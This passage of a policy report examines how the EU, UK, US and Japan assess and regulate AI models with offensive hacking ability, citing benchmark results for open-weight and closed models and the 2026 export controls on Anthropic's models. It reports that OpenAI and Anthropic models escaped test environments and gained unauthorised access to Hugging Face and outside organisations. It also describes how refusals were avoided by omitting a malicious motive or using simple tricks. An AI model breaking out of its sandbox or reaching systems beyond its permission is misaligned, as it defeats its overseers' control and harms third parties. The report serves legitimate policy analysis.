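| Report serious incidents | Possible | Possible if the developer finds out |
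| Give outside experts access for testing | Possible through an API | Easy, because they can download the model |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | The developer can only stop offering new copies |
| Recall the model | Possible by ending access | Not possible for private copies |

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore still learn about a danger after release, but it can do little to reduce it. Under the Code's incident-reporting rules, a signatory must tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines are shorter than the ten days for a death. But if criminals run a model on their own computers, the developer has no logs of that use and might never learn that its model was involved.

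A signatory has to do most of the work before it publishes a model's weights. If the model's hacking ability puts it in an unacceptable risk tier and attackers could remove every safeguard, the signatory would have to keep the weights private until it found a better safeguard or could show that the risk had fallen. A staged release might help it show this, because defenders could first use the model through an API to fix flaws. Delay alone wouldn't be enough if users had not installed the fixes.

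### Exceptions for open models and for familiar risks

The Code has no general exemption for open-weight models with systemic risk. Like the Act, it excuses some open-source developers from documentation duties, but only if their models do not pose systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, included the same condition.

Signatories no longer have to protect a model's weights from theft once they make the weights available for download. The same exemption covers a closed model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with public weights. This makes sense if the closed model is worse at everything. The wording is less clear about a model that is worse in general but better at hacking, which attackers would have good reason to steal.

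A second exception concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that a company can treat as safe. To use it for cyber offence, a company has to meet three conditions:

- It can foresee no materially different attack scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of hacking, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
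- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip the outside evaluation and some of the reporting. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

Closed and open versions of the same model could have identical test scores and still fail the third condition. If the closed version was safe only because the developer monitored its users, publishing the weights would remove that protection, and the developer could not use the closed version to avoid a full assessment of the open one.

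Using a competitor's model as the reference is even harder, because the company needs all the information that a full assessment of that model would require, including its weights. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, though downloading the weights would not tell a company everything about how the developer trained and tested them. The Code uses comparison more strictly than Williams and colleagues found in companies' own safety frameworks, because a competitor's carelessly released model does not count as safe just because it is available. Small increases could still add up if each new model became the reference for the next, which is the "boiling frog" problem again. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a company to find another reference within six months, or do the full assessment, if the original loses its safe status.

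### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. They included OpenAI and Mistral AI, which have published open-weight models, as well as Google, Microsoft and IBM. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, is also on the Commission's list.

Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the Code of "overreach". xAI therefore accepted the cyber duties but rejected those on copyright and transparency. Neither company's complaint, as reported, was specifically about cyber offence.

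TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. The European Commission does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI as signatories, although all three publish open-weight models. TechInformed did not report why the companies had not signed.

The Code therefore has the least influence over some of the best-known developers of open-weight models. Those companies still have to comply with the Act if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have not promised to set tiers for hacking ability. If the Commission learned that they used another method, it would have to judge that method.

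### The Commission's first questions

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI, a signatory to the Code, had disclosed that its models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where many developers share models. Anthropic, also a signatory, had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). A Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026) listed "cyber offense" among the systemic risks that the new rules cover.

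The Commission can now demand information and access to models, where it previously had to rely on cooperation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and request API or source code access.

It used the first of these powers in late August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman told the news agency AFP the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

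Probably fewer than 30 developers had to answer questions about hacking. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an "avalanche" of copyright requests alongside security questions to leading developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers of advanced models because it was already in close contact with them.

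Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an October speech that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. External evaluation and monitoring are closer to the risk that customers will misuse a model, and open-weight developers can do least about monitoring.

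### Testing, research and the reach of the Act

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's more cautious reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

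The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market, since the models escaped during testing. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. There is also a practical argument for their view, since a company that fears punishment for what a model does in a test may test it less thoroughly.

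People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading, since it says the duty to assess systemic risk begins during development. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to assess risk at that stage when they signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and lists isolated test environments among its security measures. But the Code is voluntary and cannot add to the Act's requirements, so these promises show only what the companies considered good practice. If any of the models were already on the market during the tests, the exemption would be harder to claim.

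Virkkunen said in October that existing rules could deal with rogue systems, Dunya News reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*.

The dispute arose from the testing practices of two companies whose models are mostly closed, but it also matters for open-weight models. If the exemption covers everything up to the day of release, the Commission would have little power over how a developer tests a model's hacking ability until it is too late to keep the weights private. A broad reading of the Act would let the Commission step in earlier.

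Otherwise the case is little help in judging whether a model is too dangerous to distribute, because it concerns what the companies' own agents did rather than how much help a customer could get with an attack. The Code would treat the agents' actions partly as loss of control. When the Act's panel of independent scientists met on 9 October, it likewise discussed what the European Commission called incidents of loss of control.

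### Mythos, Kimi K3 and the missing test case

After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the Commission had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. In her answer, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos.

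Anthropic had already limited who could use Mythos, so the EU's immediate problem was getting access to the model rather than keeping it from others. Under the rules in force at the time, the EU depended on Anthropic to offer access. Since August, it has been able to demand access for an evaluation.

Virkkunen presented an EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said that advanced AI could create exploits in minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts, and that a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, while a model needs only computing power. If that price falls sharply, attacks that only governments and rich criminal groups could afford will become available to many others. The Code's definition covers this risk under "barriers to entry". The response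 she described, cooperation with member states, AI companies and the security industry, does not depend on restricting any model.

The enforcement steps reported up to early December were requests for information, and none restricted a model's distribution on cyber grounds. The investigations that might follow concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not said whether the Asian companies it questioned in August included Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K3. If Moonshot was included, the Commission could ask how it had tested the model for hacking ability.

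## What government tests found about open-weight models and hacking

In 2024, neither NTIA nor the legislators who debated SB 1047 had much evidence of how well open-weight models could hack. By late 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan had tested several. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but was far behind the best closed models of that month. Officials could take these results as reassurance or as a sign that they had little time to prepare.

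### Britain's measure of the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison in July 2026. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking. For each, it identified closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The Institute graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months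 before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The Institute also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and then stalled. The Institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even when new. The gap of "four to seven months" therefore describes the best open model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

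For open models released between January and September 2025, the Institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the new figure is based on two models. The Institute also regards its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

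Open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are for the same amount of text and don't account for differences in progress. On tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try many more targets with the open models, at least for tasks those models can do.

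The Institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

### The American test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6.

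CAISI relied mainly on two benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The tester gives the model a flawed version of the component and the official fix, and the model tries to gain as much control as it can. It earns points for each of 16 achievements, the most serious of which is running any code the attacker likes. The benchmark measures how well a model can turn knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit, which affects how long defenders can safely take to install a fix. The other benchmark, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult security puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

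GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of the puzzles, while Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. GLM-5.2's score was a little over half of Opus 4.8's on ExploitBench and about four-fifths of it on the puzzles.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 to be on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This does not contradict CAISI's findings, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A law that restricted models with "frontier" hacking ability would therefore have to specify which skill it covers.

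The ranking also depended on the test in 2025. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it published scores for several older models. On the Cybench benchmark, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks and the closed Opus 4 solved 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 led 66.7% to 42.2%.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't. An attacker could therefore avoid refusals by leaving out the motive. CAISI did not test copies of the model with the refusal training removed, which would refuse less often.

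CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for the ability tests. That is the right way to compare skill, but it means CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot use.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

NTIA had worried that evidence about an open model would come only after its release, but British and American officials published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, just before the release of its weights. Moonshot AI had offered the model through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July.

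*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 above GLM-5.2 and "significantly below" the leading closed models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

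However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April. DigitalToday reported that GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts that spring. By July, a model whose developer was about to publish its weights could, at least occasionally, complete an attack that no model had completed before April.

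K3's one success in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so ten runs are too few to establish that it was worse than GPT-5.5 at this task. The difference between K3 and the best closed models, which completed six or seven runs out of ten, is clearer. If K3's true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the early failures might alert the victim.

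The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot then published the weights. The agencies updated their page on 12 August but still called the assessment preliminary. It includes no results for versions that outsiders had fine-tuned for hacking.

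K3 is also hard to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. It came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A criminal can ignore the licence but still needs enough computing power to run the model.

### GLM-5.3 and the test that nearly missed it

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3.

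The developer writes on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. A legal threshold based on computing power could miss such an improvement.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench in October, giving each model one try at each of the 41 tasks. The news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how their software handled the model's reasoning, then ran the test again. This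 time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of control on eight tasks and achieved full code execution on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task, and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3's 41 attempts cost an estimated $679 in total. Weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that the spread of advanced exploit-writing ability to open models was "limited".

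The table gives ExploitBench scores from the three sets of government tests as a percentage of the available points.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, early July | UK AISI and CAISI, late July | Japan, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 24 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | not tested | 32 | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | not yet released | not yet released | 52.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | not listed separately | 32.6 |
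| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | not listed separately | not tested |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | not listed separately | not tested |
| Leading US models, average | Closed | not given | 76.2 | not tested |

Scores for the same model differ by a few points from one tester to another, so small gaps between models mean little. CAISI later gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, but it counted the best of three tries. Differences between testers are less likely to explain larger gaps, such as GLM-5.3's lead of almost 20 points over Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test. However, the Japanese testers had adjusted their settings only for the two GLM models.

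The first Japanese run shows a problem with any law based on test scores. Under a rule that restricted models above some score, GLM-5.3 would have passed easily because of a fault in the test software. Developers who want to publish a model have little reason to look for such faults. A low score shows only that a particular set-up did not bring out the ability. The Japanese institute made this point about open models, since attackers can change the tools and instructions as they like.

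Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's September assessment found it to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards switched on.

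The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

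### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones, a test on a simulated network, starts with the attacker already inside, so it skips what may be the hardest part of an attack. Its designers deliberately included a route through the network, and there are no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes the test might fail against a bank but still succeed against one of the many small companies with old software and nobody watching for attacks.

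ExploitBench is similarly limited because it tests one browser component in isolation, without the barriers that normally keep a compromised component from reaching the rest of the computer. Its flaws are also public, so a model may have seen explanations of them during training. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws deliberately added to open-source code, and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when they told it not to.

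An experiment by the research group Epoch AI avoids some of these problems. Software makers often publish a fix before users receive it, and in the meantime anyone can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Because the fixes were new and the targets were complete browsers, memorization and missing defenses are less likely to explain the result. This is the strongest of these findings about real software, although the researchers did not attack any real users.

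None of the government tests included human attackers, so they measured what a model could do by itself rather than uplift, which is how much it helps a person. Results for a model working alone can understate or overstate uplift. An experienced hacker could take over at the step where GLM-5.2 stalled, complete it and hand control back, so the two together might do much better than the model's average suggests. A beginner might not be able to install the model or recognise when it was wrong. Measuring uplift would take an experiment in which similar people attempt the same attacks with and without the model, ideally with a third group using a closed model with its safeguards on. Tests of models working alone cannot show whether the benefit differs between novices, criminal groups and states, as Britain's intelligence analysts had expected.

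### Recorded attacks

The 2023 Scattered Spider case, in which criminals apparently used Llama 2 to write scripts, is no longer the only reported use of an open-weight model by attackers. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who took over other people's cloud systems and ran open-weight models on them. This lets attackers avoid paying for computing and leaves the developer with no account to ban. The report, as described by 日本時事新聞, does not establish how much the models helped.

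The best-known attacks carried out largely by AI involved closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It also mentions August 2026 reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country, but it does not name the model.

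This pattern partly reflects how much developers can observe about the use of their models. Anthropic could describe the spying campaign because it had records of its customers' activity, but no developer has such records for private copies of an open-weight model. A low number of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

Attackers may also have less use for a model's most impressive skills than the benchmarks imply. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in September that criminals were clearly using AI for phishing, copying websites and some of the work of an attack. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) attributes the lack of a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws to the fact that flaws several years old still work well enough. If that is right, ExploitBench measures an ability that most criminals do not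 yet need, though they could adopt it quickly once it became the easier option.

### The figures against three baselines

How much risk K3 or GLM-5.3 added depends on what attackers would have used instead.

Open-weight models probably add a large risk beyond that of search engines and ordinary hacking tools, but its size cannot be determined from the government tests because none included a group that worked without AI. The only human comparison for The Last Ones is an estimate that it would take an expert 20 hours, and a search engine could not do that work for a criminal who has no expert.

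It is less clear how much K3 adds to what criminals can already get from closed models. K3 scored 32%, compared with 76.2% for the leading closed models, so a criminal who could freely use those models would gain nothing from K3. But the agencies tested the leading models with their filters switched off, and their assessment does not show how much help a criminal could get from the public versions. If those filters work as well as Anthropic reports for its own, K3 adds a good deal.

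K3 was a modest step beyond existing open models. It scored eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the range. A regulator applying NTIA's definition could reasonably have allowed it. GLM-5.3 then raised the number of full code executions from zero to seven on the same 41 tasks, though a different laboratory ran the test. In an example of the "boiling frog" problem, anyone who judges the next open model against GLM-5.3 will start from a much higher baseline than those who judged K3 only weeks earlier.

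### Far behind and close behind

An open model can score far below current closed models even if it is only a few months behind them, meaning that closed models performed at its level a few months ago. This happens when closed models improve quickly enough to produce a large difference in scores in that time.

CAISI rates models by ability and tasks by difficulty, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two ratings. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving the same task. As a hypothetical example, suppose closed models gain 80 points a month and an open model is five months behind, a difference of 400 points. If the best closed model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the open model's are 1 to 10, a success rate of about 9%. Although 9% is far below 50%, an open model will solve the same task half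 the time five months later if progress continues.

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones matters more to a government worried about attacks than the gap in their scores, which is more useful to a company deciding which model to buy. A hospital's defences have to withstand whatever attackers can obtain next spring, however much better the newest closed model is by then. The British institute calls the time gap "preparation time" for defenders.

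After GLM-5.3's release, Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch combines different benchmarks. On 1 December, the British institute reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. If open models stayed six or seven months behind, one of them would be able to do the same in the first half of 2027, but a single release can shorten or lengthen the gap.

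A government has limited options in that time. Japan's institute suggests that companies use test results like its own to choose which flaws to fix first, though it has not tested whether this would improve their choices. Restricting a model takes longer, perhaps longer than the "policymaking runway" NTIA had hoped for. NTIA's review took nine months, and the governor vetoed SB 1047 more than seven months after it was introduced. At the speed measured in 2026, an open model could match the closed model that prompted such a process before the process ended.

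## The 2026 US orders on models with strong cyber capabilities

A government can act much faster against a closed model than an open-weight one, because the developer can switch a closed model off. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary tests of how well new AI models can hack. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing controls on two models the company had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers. Public accounts of the letter cite cyberattacks as the reason. The government published almost none of its evidence, and it withdrew the controls after 18 days.

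### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the first restriction voluntarily. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. These organisations were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

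The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains why. Over a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had already patched:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
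- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

This was better evidence than NTIA had in 2024. The flaws were in real software, the model found nearly all of them without human guidance, and the people who fixed them could confirm they existed. But outsiders could check only a small part of the claim. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April. The findings also came from the company's own researchers, so they do not measure how much a criminal would gain from the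 model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did publish a 244-page model card on the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic expected other developers, including some that might be less careful, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It planned to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its best models with fewer filters.

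### The executive order of 2 June

Officials started with informal arrangements. In May, several large companies agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. Officials were not blocking releases, but Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggested that the reviews could still affect how and when models reached the public. Trump was considering an executive order that would have asked for 90 days of early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that he abandoned that draft in May and that the version he signed in June asks for up to 30 days.

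The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The government develops classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.
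2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Only a model's cyber capability brings it into this process, whereas Biden's order also counted other dangers, such as biological weapons. Coverage under Trump's order does not depend on computing power, so it could include the small, specialised hacking model that Newsom thought SB 1047 would miss. The process also resembles the early-warning tests of closed models that NTIA proposed in 2024. However, the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer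 may not know in advance whether its model will meet it.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a public release could come much later. The order also has no provision for a model that the government tests and considers too dangerous to release.

The whole process is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or distributing models, so the order alone could not justify a restriction, however well a model could hack. But the disclaimer covers only the powers in that section, and the government keeps the powers it already had under other laws, such as export controls.

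Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. The order directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

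Ropes & Gray warned in its analysis of the order that voluntary schemes tend to become expectations once most large companies take part. It also thought foreign developers might be reluctant to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can count giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States.

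Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as the recall of a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

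Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign person; Anthropic disables the model for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No licence required for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence still required |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn; Anthropic announces that the government has cleared release to US organisations | Controls withdrawn; Anthropic announces a gradual return |

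Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the second letter. In it, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not describe the safeguards, and he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States.

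Fox Business reported the withdrawal four days later, in Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The government still had influence over who could use Mythos 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before extending access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

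### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Commerce has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in the method but called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

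*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds Lutnick gave.

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations, which put the Act into practice, let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

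Both could cover cyberattack, though neither mentions it. A model that finds unknown flaws and writes exploits would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepted that the reported abilities of these models gave Commerce a factual basis for that concern. Its objections concerned what Commerce may control and whom the controls may cover.

The law applies to goods, software and technology, and defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which Commerce had controlled a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone sold AI models like these.

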